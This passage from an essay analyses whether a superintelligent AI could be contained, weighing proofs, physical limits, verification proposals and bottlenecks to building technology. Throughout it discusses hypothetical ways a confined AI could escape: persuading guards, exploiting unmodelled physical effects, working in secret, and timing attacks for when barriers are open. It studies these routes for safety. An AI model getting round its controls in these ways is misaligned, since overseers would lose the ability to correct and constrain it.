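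Overseers could protect themselves by rejecting every plan they do not fully understand. This would turn the purpose-based rule into a list of permitted things, limited to what they understand and consider safe, with the same drawback as other permitted lists. A 10th-century ruler who followed this policy would have avoided any danger hidden in the blueprint of an air conditioner, but he would have had to keep cooling his house with river water.

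## Limits set by mathematics and physics

Rejecting every plan that people do not fully understand is safe, but it rules out many useful plans. Overseers could approve many more if they also had barriers that no plan can get past, because failing to recognise a dangerous plan would then matter less. Premise 3, that the system finds an unblocked option, is false for such a barrier because no unblocked option exists.

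"Impossible" can mean that a mathematical proof from specified axioms rules something out, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that", a distinction that *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes from Yudkowsky. Only a proof covers options nobody has imagined, and it protects people only if the real barrier satisfies its axioms.

### Logic and physical law

In the simplest case, tic-tac-toe, nobody can win against perfect play. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so a computer can quickly check every possible game, and therefore every strategy within the rules.

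A more practical limit is how much information a confined AI can send out. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) notes that Yampolskiy once proposed letting such an AI answer only yes or no. Twenty answers can form only 2²⁰ different sequences, or about a million, so they couldn't convey a new blueprint ten million bits long. But the AI could still use them to pick out one of a million blueprints that people already have, and a single "yes" could do harm if the question was whether a reactor is safe to start.

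Physical laws set limits too. Energy is conserved, so a machine powered only by a 100 watt-hour battery cannot lift a one-tonne car more than about 37 metres, however ingenious its design. Nothing travels faster than light, so a computer on Mars would need at least about six minutes to detect an event on Earth and get a response back, even when the planets are closest.

These limits give good protection against harms that require a lot of energy or a signal over a great distance, but persuading a guard requires neither. A signal traveling at the speed of light could reach the other side of the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, faster than a person can react. Designers also have to count every source of energy, because the battery limit fails if the machine can plug itself into a wall socket.

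### The one-time pad

An encryption method called the one-time pad produces messages that no intelligence could decipher by studying the encrypted text. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s.

Suppose a general will send one of two orders, "attack" (1) or "wait" (0). An enemy thinks there is a 30 percent chance of "attack". The general tosses a coin that only the general and the recipient can see. If it lands heads, the general sends the other number instead, and if it lands tails, the general sends the number unchanged.

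The enemy intercepts a 1. This could be "attack" with tails, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or "wait" with heads, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The chance that the order is "attack" is therefore

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.3.

The enemy thought the chance was 30 percent before seeing the message and should still think so afterwards.

A longer message needs one coin toss for each of its *n* bits. For any possible message *m* and any encrypted text *c*, exactly one sequence of tosses turns *m* into *c*, and that sequence has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Since the probability is the same for every *m*, it cancels out of the calculation:

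*P*(*m* given *c*) = *P*(*m*).

An enemy with unlimited computing power could try every key, but this would produce every possible message of that length. The enemy could not tell from the encrypted text which one the general wrote.

The proof requires a key that is random, secret, as long as the message and never used again. If the general uses the same key twice, the enemy can combine the two encrypted texts so that the key cancels out, which reveals how the messages differ. Soviet intelligence services reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which allowed American codebreakers to read parts of their messages.

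The one-time pad doesn't hide a message's length or the time it was sent, and it can't stop anyone from stealing the key or questioning the recipient. A superintelligence that wanted the message would have to try to exploit one of these weaknesses, which the proof of the pad's secrecy does not cover.

### Barriers that depend on the cost of computing

The one-time pad requires the two sides to first share a secret key as long as everything they will ever send, so most encryption uses a short key instead. With a short key, an intercepted message of ordinary length usually contains enough information to identify the original text, and only the difficulty of computing that text keeps it secret.

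A cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 10⁵¹ years to try them all. We can be confident that nobody will break such a cipher by trying every key, but the weaknesses announced in December 2026 are a reminder that there may be a shortcut. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule one out, because it would show only that some cases of certain problems are hard, and a cipher has to be hard to break with almost any key.

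A limit that rules out finding a perfect solution may also leave good ones within reach. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ possible positions, according to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026). The same imaginary computer would need about 3 billion billion years to examine them one at a time. Yet chess programs beat every human after examining only a tiny fraction of them. A constraint that relies on a problem taking too much computation to solve is therefore much stronger if an attacker gains nothing by coming close, as with a combination lock.

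### Prediction in chaotic systems

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely adds only about ten days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring them a million times more precisely adds about 20 days. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments and models could extend that period somewhat, but quantum physics rules out perfect measurements.

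Chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Nobody yet knows how far the brain as a whole is chaotic.

Several readers replied that an agent can often get what it wants without a detailed forecast. People cope with the weather by building roofs, for example. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict. Human manipulators regularly succeed with people whose thoughts they cannot predict in detail, and a swindler who writes to a million strangers doesn't need to know which of them will answer.

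Steering a chaotic system usually requires repeated corrections. One reader suggested that if a weak superintelligence had to keep intervening to control someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free that person. If so, limiting how long any one person talks to the system would help constrain it. The limit would work better against lasting control than against a single act, such as a guard opening a door, because the guard couldn't undo that by reconsidering the next day.

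### The theorem that nobody can compute containment

The limits described so far restrict the AI, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that mathematics also restricts the people trying to contain it. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can answer this correctly for every program and input. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

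Alfonseca and colleagues show that judging whether programs are harmful is at least as hard:

1. Take any program T, running where it cannot affect the outside world.
2. Write a new program that runs T and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and otherwise does none.
4. Suppose a checker could correctly judge whether any program is harmful.
5. Its verdict on the new program would reveal whether T stops, for any T. Turing proved that no method can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

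"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, receive input as complex as the state of the world, and perform at least one harmful action. It concludes that total containment is impossible.

#### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem applies to a checker that has to judge every program correctly, and it doesn't show that any particular program is beyond checking. Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that Turing's result does not prevent people from predicting some programs.

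The theorem's definition of containment is also demanding. A control strategy has to stop the system when it would do harm and allow it to act whenever it would not. A safety engineer might be content with the first requirement. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 programs, of which 600 are harmless. It proves that 400 are safe and refuses the other 600. It has wrongly refused 200 harmless programs but approved no harmful ones. The theorem does not rule out such a checker. It implies that any checker that never approves a harmful program will refuse some harmless ones or never finish judging them.

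The proof also assumes that the system can perform a harmful action. Once the program finishes T, nothing stops it from doing harm. If a physical barrier blocks every harmful action, nobody needs to predict whether the program will attempt one. Designers may be unable to build such a barrier, but the theorem is not evidence of this, because it assumes that no barrier exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, for instance in train scheduling, but they think these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but computability theory does not establish this.

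#### Systems designed to be checked

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and proposes building AI systems from parts with proven properties instead. It also proposes that each system be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps. If the system's input is *L* bits long, people can then in principle test all 2*ᴸ* possible inputs. Testing them all is infeasible for most systems, because a 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

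More practically, Melo and colleagues suggest having a second program judge every output as it appears and replace any it rejects with a harmless default, so nobody has to test all the inputs in advance. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that cannot recognise the side effect of a new device would let the blueprint through.

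Gumbau Mezquita replies that even if people can check one fixed system, no algorithm can determine for every system whether it will still be safe after it next changes its own code. This objection is important because developers expect advanced AI to improve itself. But the refusing checker can help here too. Developers could require a proof that each new version is safe and will require the same kind of proof before changing itself again. If the first version is safe and every proof is correct, all later versions will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices, because a system that has to prove every change safe must give up some changes it could otherwise make.

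*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and shows that if people trust such a system, there will be problems that a person can easily solve and the system cannot. The sentence "This system will never confirm this sentence" illustrates why. If the system confirms it, the system has made a false claim. A safe system therefore never confirms it, which makes the sentence true, and a person who trusts the system can see that. Engineering cannot remove this limit entirely, though it may matter little in practice because few useful tasks resemble this sentence.

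### Proofs of safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They propose that people write down what a program must never do. An AI would then write the program together with a proof that the program follows these rules, and a simple checker would confirm the proof. They want these checks built into infrastructure throughout the world, so that computers, drones and laboratory machines run only programs with a valid proof.

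The proposal relies on the fact that proofs are often hard to find but easy to check. One checker that can verify proofs from almost any branch of mathematics is only 300 lines long. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, or be as clever as it is. This also answers Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, at least where the supervised system has to supply the proof. In 2023 the plan depended on AI becoming much better at proving theorems, and AI had improved that much by late 2026.

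Tegmark and Omohundro go further by arguing that proof is the only path to guaranteed safety. They cite a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that if a statement has no proof from a set of axioms, it must be false in at least one situation that fits the axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. The inference works if the axioms describe the machine completely. If they leave something out, the property may fail only in situations that could never occur. For example, an engineer whose axioms omit that a door is made of steel might be unable to prove that a mouse can't push it open, even though no mouse could.

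#### The model and the device

A more serious problem arises when the axioms are wrong. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe three parts that a guarantee needs:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

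The certificate therefore covers the model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to confirm that the landing software was free of certain kinds of internal flaws, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

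Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. A laboratory machine might come with a flawless proof but contain a defective transistor or a hidden part added at the factory. Checking would require a close physical inspection, and giving inspectors the access they need could create new security risks.

Proofs about harm to living things would be harder still. Dickson notes that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was near the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A reader who defended the proposal replied that its supporters wanted something narrower, such as proof that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. That is much more realistic, but it would only guarantee that the machine obeyed a list of forbidden things, and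 the list could still omit dangers that nobody foresaw.

Omohundro told another reader that he was concentrating on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, for instance by proving that a computer will not reveal its secret keys to a specified class of attackers. In his reply to Dickson, he pointed out that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind, so they don't have to verify existing software. This argument is convincing for a password checker, whose correct behaviour is easy to describe, but less so for a chatbot, because its designers would need a model of everyone who might read its answers.

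### A circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer exploited a part of a device that the designers had left out of their plans. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but Layzell gave the computer only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

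An evolutionary program searched for the circuit. It built each candidate on the real board, scored the output, then combined and altered the best candidates to make new ones. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell also gave points for any strong signal to get the process started.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well, but the researchers examined their output and found that these circuits were not oscillating steadily. They appeared to have picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the brief test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, so the program had in effect built a radio receiver without being given one or asked for one.

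Other circuits depended on equally odd features of the laboratory. Some worked only while a measuring instrument was plugged in, because they used it as a path for current. Others stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the researchers simulated the oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

Suppose engineers had tried to prove beforehand that the board could not receive radio signals. An ordinary circuit diagram shows which parts are connected and represents the tracks between them as perfect wires with no length. That model contains no aerial, so the engineers could have written a valid proof, and the real board would still have picked up the signals. Yudkowsky's imaginary tic-tac-toe player, which turns its transistors into a transmitter, would exploit the same omission.

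The search program contained no information about radio and did no planning. A superintelligence would understand electromagnetism and could look for such effects deliberately, so it would probably find more of them. But Layzell's program could test thousands of circuits on real hardware, while a confined system might have no way to rewire anything. The evolved circuits were also fragile. Replacing the transistors in one oscillator with supposedly identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent.

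A good metal enclosure around the board would have blocked the radio signals even if nobody had foreseen them, but stopping current from flowing through the measuring instrument would have required a separate barrier.

### Could new physics remove the limits?

Designers who rely on physical laws also have to consider whether those laws are correct. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that modern physical theories specify the range of energies and forces in which they apply. Once physicists have tested a theory within that range, they can be confident that it will stay accurate there, even if a deeper theory replaces it elsewhere. Newton's theory of gravity specified no such range, so nobody could tell from the theory itself where it would fail.

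Omohundro used Carroll's argument in his reply to Dickson. He wrote that known physics covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves less than ten. An AI trying to exploit unknown physics would probably need extreme conditions that an ordinary computer cannot produce.

Another reader offered to bet that some everyday experience depends on physics nobody understands yet. He pointed out that scientists could not have used quantum theory alone to work out how water freezes under pressure. A third reader replied that the known laws would give the right answer, given a powerful enough computer. Both may be right, because people can know a law without knowing all its consequences.

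Unknown consequences of known physical laws are probably a greater danger to human constraints than unknown laws. Physicists had understood radio waves for about a century when Layzell's circuits surprised him, and the air conditioner works by laws that already applied in the 10th century. Carroll's argument gives good reason to believe that a superintelligence in an ordinary building could not break the law of conservation of energy, but almost no reason to believe that people have thought of everything that law permits.

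New physics could not make a mathematical proof false, but it could undermine the assumptions needed to apply the proof to a real system. Shannon's proof, for example, applies only while the key is secret, and a new kind of sensor might read the key through a wall.

### Limits far above human ability

At many tasks, as Heninger and Johnson accept, the limits leave plenty of room above human ability.

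| Task | What people can do unaided | What the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Playing tic-tac-toe | Play perfectly | Perfect play |
| Reading a one-time pad without the key | Learn the message's length | The same |
| Playing chess | Lose to good programs | Perfect play, which nobody has worked out |
| Sending a signal | About 120 metres a second along the fastest nerves | 300 million metres a second |

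The first two limits apply equally to people and to a superintelligence. The last, the speed of light, allows signals to travel about 2.5 million times faster than they do in a nerve, so it does little to protect people from a faster opponent.

One reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson imagined an AI that could do as much as 10 trillion unusually able people working together, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. It would still obey the laws of physics, and it could not forecast the weather a year ahead. If people encrypted a message with a one-time pad, the AI could not decipher it without the key, but it could think at length about how to get the key from the person who kept it.

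## From an idea to a working technology

The laws of physics permit many devices that nobody has built. A superintelligence might think of one quickly, but it could not use the device until somebody had built a working version. Premise 4, that the system can act before people respond, therefore depends on how long the building takes and how much of the work people would notice.

### What an invention needs besides the idea

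Having the idea for a technology can be a small part of the work of developing it. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months several physicists had seen that it might make a bomb possible. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. By the end of that year, the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had cost about $2 billion. More than 80 percent of the money went to the plants that made the uranium and plutonium, and about 4 percent went to the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the bomb.

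Most inventions need the same things on a smaller scale:

- data, such as measurements of how readily uranium atoms split;
- experiments, because a design that works on paper may fail in practice;
- materials, which may be rare or hard to purify;
- tools, some of which somebody has to invent first;
- labour, either human or robotic;
- money to pay for all of this;
- time for materials to arrive, reactions to finish and builders to build.

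Some of this work is hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. But more than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and most of them did not know what they were making. To build something, an AI system would also have to order parts, rent space and hire people. Someone could notice at each step, but many steps would look like ordinary business.

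### The part that does not speed up

Suppose a share *p* of a project becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. The overall gain in speed is therefore

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Soares give an everyday example in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their book. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding to the shop and back on a horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to an hour and 12 minutes. Here *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10, so the gain is 1 / (1/3 + 2/30) = 2.5. Even a car that arrived instantly would give a gain of only 3, because the shopper would still spend an hour choosing food.

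| Share of the work that speeds up | Gain if that share is 10 times faster | Gain if it is 1,000 times faster | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Suppose a new weapon would take people ten years to develop, six of them spent thinking and four spent waiting for experiments, deliveries and construction. A system that thought a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about two days. It would still need the other four years, which would give people a long time to notice the project.

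### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic but think a superintelligence would shorten the slow part too. It could infer the result of a new test from old observations. It could find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests at once instead of one careful test. It could also test many things in a single complicated experiment, because it could easily untangle the results.

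These savings multiply. Suppose the four years of waiting in the weapon project consist of 48 month-long tests. If better analysis makes half of them unnecessary and the system can run the remaining 24 four at a time, the testing takes six months. The whole project is then 20 times faster than before, whereas faster thinking alone could make it at most 2.5 times faster.

But tests can run at the same time only if none depends on the result of another. If each of the remaining 24 tests needs the result of the one before, they will take two years no matter how many laboratories the system rents. Renting more laboratories also makes the project easier to notice.

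Simulation can replace some tests completely. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems have learned to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. This works because engineers already know the equations for how a robot's limbs move, and a computer can solve them quickly. Biology is harder to simulate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, new "virtual cell" models try to predict how cells respond to drugs without laboratory work, but scientists still have to check the predictions by experiment.

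Another suggestion is to skip the tests and build a device that works whichever of the ten best guesses turns out to be true. That is sensible when one fact is in doubt. But if five facts are in doubt, each with ten possible answers, and they affect one another, the device has to work for 100,000 combinations.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers release unfinished software and repair it as it breaks, because they can easily try things out. Engineers can't do that with a probe, so they think much harder before launch. The comparison shows that people substitute thought for experiments when experiments are hard to run. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, so the substitute has worked poorly for human engineers. A superintelligence would presumably do better, though it might have more to lose from a failure, since a device that exploded in testing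 could alert the people it was trying to get past.

#### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of reasoning getting ahead of experiment is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which describes gravity as a bending of space and time. They say eight years passed before astronomers tested the theory on new data, by photographing stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. In their view, the delay held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

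The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein published an early calculation of how far the Sun would bend starlight. He finished the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. His 1911 figure was half the correct one. A German expedition that set out to measure the bending during a 1914 eclipse would have found the figure wrong, but the First World War began and the Russians interned the astronomers.

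He found the mistake without them, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But he could check his final theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had been recording the planet's movements for some 200 years. A superintelligence could also draw on the huge amount of existing data, and could probably learn far more from it than people have. It would have more difficulty with a question on which nobody had collected data.

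General relativity was also ready to use as soon as Einstein worked it out, but satellite navigation, which depends on it, could not be built until there were rockets, satellites and atomic clocks. Navigation satellites need a correction for relativity because clocks in orbit run at a slightly different rate from clocks on the ground. In 1977, 62 years after Einstein finished his theory, engineers launched a test satellite with the correction switched off. They watched its clock for about three weeks, saw that it drifted about as much as the theory predicted, and switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly cite this as an example of preparing for both possibilities.

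#### The Human Genome Project

Their other historical example is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the complete sequence of human DNA. People expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, researchers kept finding and removing bottlenecks, and mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better methods and equipment.

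The Human Genome Project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, which made it only about 15 percent faster than planned. The fastest progress also came earlier than Yudkowsky and Soares say. Scientists had a rough draft of about 90 percent of the genome by June 2000, almost three years before the project ended. The project left out about 8 percent of the genome because its machines couldn't read some highly repetitive stretches, and other researchers completed those only in 2022.

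Later events are better evidence for their view. Clever people did eventually remove the bottleneck, by building new machines that made sequencing thousands of times cheaper. This took a couple of decades and several generations of equipment, and we can't tell from the example how much of that time a superintelligence could have saved.

### How fast technology could advance

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks in *Machines of Loving Grace* how much it would help to have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He lists five things that might hold them back:

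- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, customs and a reluctance to hurt people rule out many shortcuts.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can move.

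Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, for instance by inventing lab-dish tests that replace animal tests. Even with these limits, he predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, in a passage reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering. He thinks a few major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that more and better researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He notes that scientists had known about the natural bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it.

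Amodei says his fourth limit applies only to an AI that doesn't want to break laws or harm people. It wouldn't apply here, because under premise 5 the system's aims conflict with its constraints. Forecasts about medicine may also overstate how long a harmful technology would take, because a company needs years of clinical trials to show that a drug is safe, and developing a poison wouldn't require them. But an AI working against its overseers would have to keep its work secret, which a drug company doesn't have to do.

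Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, one contributor doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks have no way round them. This doubt applies premise 1 to obstacles that nobody designed. Amodei could reply that his forecast already allows for the discovery of many ways round them, but neither he nor the contributor knows how many there are to find.

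#### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect much slower change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, argues that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that a long chain of events lies between a more capable AI and any effect on society. Benefits and risks arise when people use AI, so people have many chances to shape the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even for an AI that improved itself.

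In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows invention, because an AI that has learned what it can from the internet has to learn the rest by doing. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. He also compares AI to electricity, which required changes in how factories were organised.

Their argument is strong where a technology needs customers. A car company has to satisfy regulators, insurers and millions of drivers, but an AI trying to defeat a constraint might need only one device that worked once, and nobody would have to adopt it. Narayanan's point about learning by doing is more relevant here. The V-2's engineers were still changing its design long after they thought it was ready. An AI that could test its invention only in secret would have fewer chances to find design faults.

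#### Forethought's century in a decade

At the other extreme, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Forethought is a research organisation, and Will MacAskill, a philosopher, is one of the paper's authors. The estimate has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the research effort of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year.
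2. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and extra researchers get in each other's way. Allowing for both, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade.
3. Experiments and equipment don't grow as fast as thinking does. To allow for this, Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold.
4. Once AI systems match human researchers, their total effort should grow at least ten-million-fold in ten years, even on cautious assumptions.

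The argument depends on step 3. Forethought assumes that enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In the formula for the shopping trip, such a shortage limits progress no matter how much thinking is added. Which assumption is right varies by field, and Forethought itself expects less acceleration in areas such as drug development and particle physics. But it argues that a century of average progress doesn't require every field to advance, and that researchers with unlimited time to think would choose their experiments extremely well.

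The average across fields is useful for judging how strange the 2040s will be, but it may understate the risk that an AI escapes a constraint. The AI could choose the field with the fewest bottlenecks, so the constraint's designers would have to worry about that field.

### What scientists report so far

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 percent thought their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data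 collection.

This is what we would expect if AI speeds up ideas more than tests. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI increases the number it thinks of from ten to 30, its backlog will grow by 20 a month. It can still make more discoveries if AI helps its scientists choose which ideas to test. If one in 20 of the ideas they tested used to work and now one in five does, they will make four times as many discoveries with the same number of tests.

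The survey can't show whether this is happening, because it asked scientists for their impressions and did not count discoveries. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders.

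A second source is Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), says that gathering data takes 28.6 percent of scientists' research time but accounted for only 11.5 percent of sessions with the ordinary version of Claude. Scientists hardly used that version for the fifth of tasks AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work.

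Anthropic also modelled how much AI could raise scientific output on a fixed budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the results:

| Field | With present AI, widely adopted | If AI did all the non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and statistics | About 2 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.4 times | 3 to 4 times |

Physical tasks take about 40 percent of researchers' time in chemistry, biology and materials science. If each result still needed the same amount of physical work, the gain could not exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. A gain of three or four is possible only if each result also takes less physical work, for instance because scientists run fewer experiments. So the model seems to allow some of the substitution that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but its upper limit on the gain is still low. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts, and they leave out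 most of the cost of equipment and materials.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98 percent of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had signed up for an academic version of ChatGPT, and all three researchers who ran the study are affiliated with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

#### Automated laboratories

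Robots could remove the bottleneck if they did the experiments too. In 2023 the researchers who run the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. A person would have taken much longer. But outside chemists examined the results and argued that none of the materials was new. The robots had mixed and heated the ingredients quickly, and the mistake was in identifying the products.

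In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that an AI system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. Materials scientists who looked at them concluded that they were "mostly junk", according to Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*. A computer can list structures far faster than anyone can find out which are worth making.

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, has built virtual laboratories in which AI systems plan research. He told Hall that physical laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. These limits are as of 2026 and may not last. Thousands of cheap, general-purpose robotic laboratories would give a superintelligence much more of what it needed, and control over who could send them instructions would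 matter a great deal to anyone trying to slow it down.

### How quickly defenders respond

Premise 4 compares two speeds, and so far only the inventor's has come into it. Suppose that after people close one way past a constraint, it takes *T* years on average for somebody to find another, and that people then need *R* years to close that one. Each round lasts *T* + *R* years, and a way past is open for *R* of them. Over many rounds, some route is therefore open for this share of the time:

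*R* / (*T* + *R*).

In one imaginary case, attackers find a new flaw in a program about 60 days after its makers repaired the last one, and each repair takes five days. In another, somebody finds a weakness in a widely used type of equipment about once in 20 years, and replacing the equipment everywhere takes five years.

| Case | *T* | *R* | Share of time that a route is open |
|---|---|---|---|
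| Software flaw | 60 days | 5 days | 8% |
| Attackers become 10 times faster | 6 days | 5 days | 45% |
| Defenders become 10 times faster too | 6 days | Half a day | 8% |
| Equipment with a weakness | 20 years | 5 years | 20% |
| Attackers become 10 times faster | 2 years | 5 years | 71% |
| Defenders do a fifth of their work 10 times faster | 2 years | 4.1 years | 67% |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, neither gains an advantage. The makers of the software might keep pace, since AI is good at both finding flaws and writing repairs. The owners of the equipment can't keep up. AI helps them design a replacement, but most of the five years goes on budgets, deliveries and installation, so the formula that limits the inventor of a weapon also applies to them.

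Forethought points out that if the events of the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the talks, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached. AI advisers could help leaders think, but voters, courts and parliaments would move at about their present speed unless people changed how they work.

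*R* includes the time it takes to notice that a route exists, which could be very long if the attacker uses it quietly. The calculation leaves out how long an attack takes, whether the damage can be undone, and how many barriers there are. A route that is open for a day is harmless if an attack needs a week, but disastrous if it needs a minute and nobody can undo the damage. Having several barriers helps a lot. If a system has to get past three at once, and each is open 20 percent of the time independently of the others, all three are open together 0.8 percent of the time, or about three days a year. A system could wait for those days if it could tell when they came.

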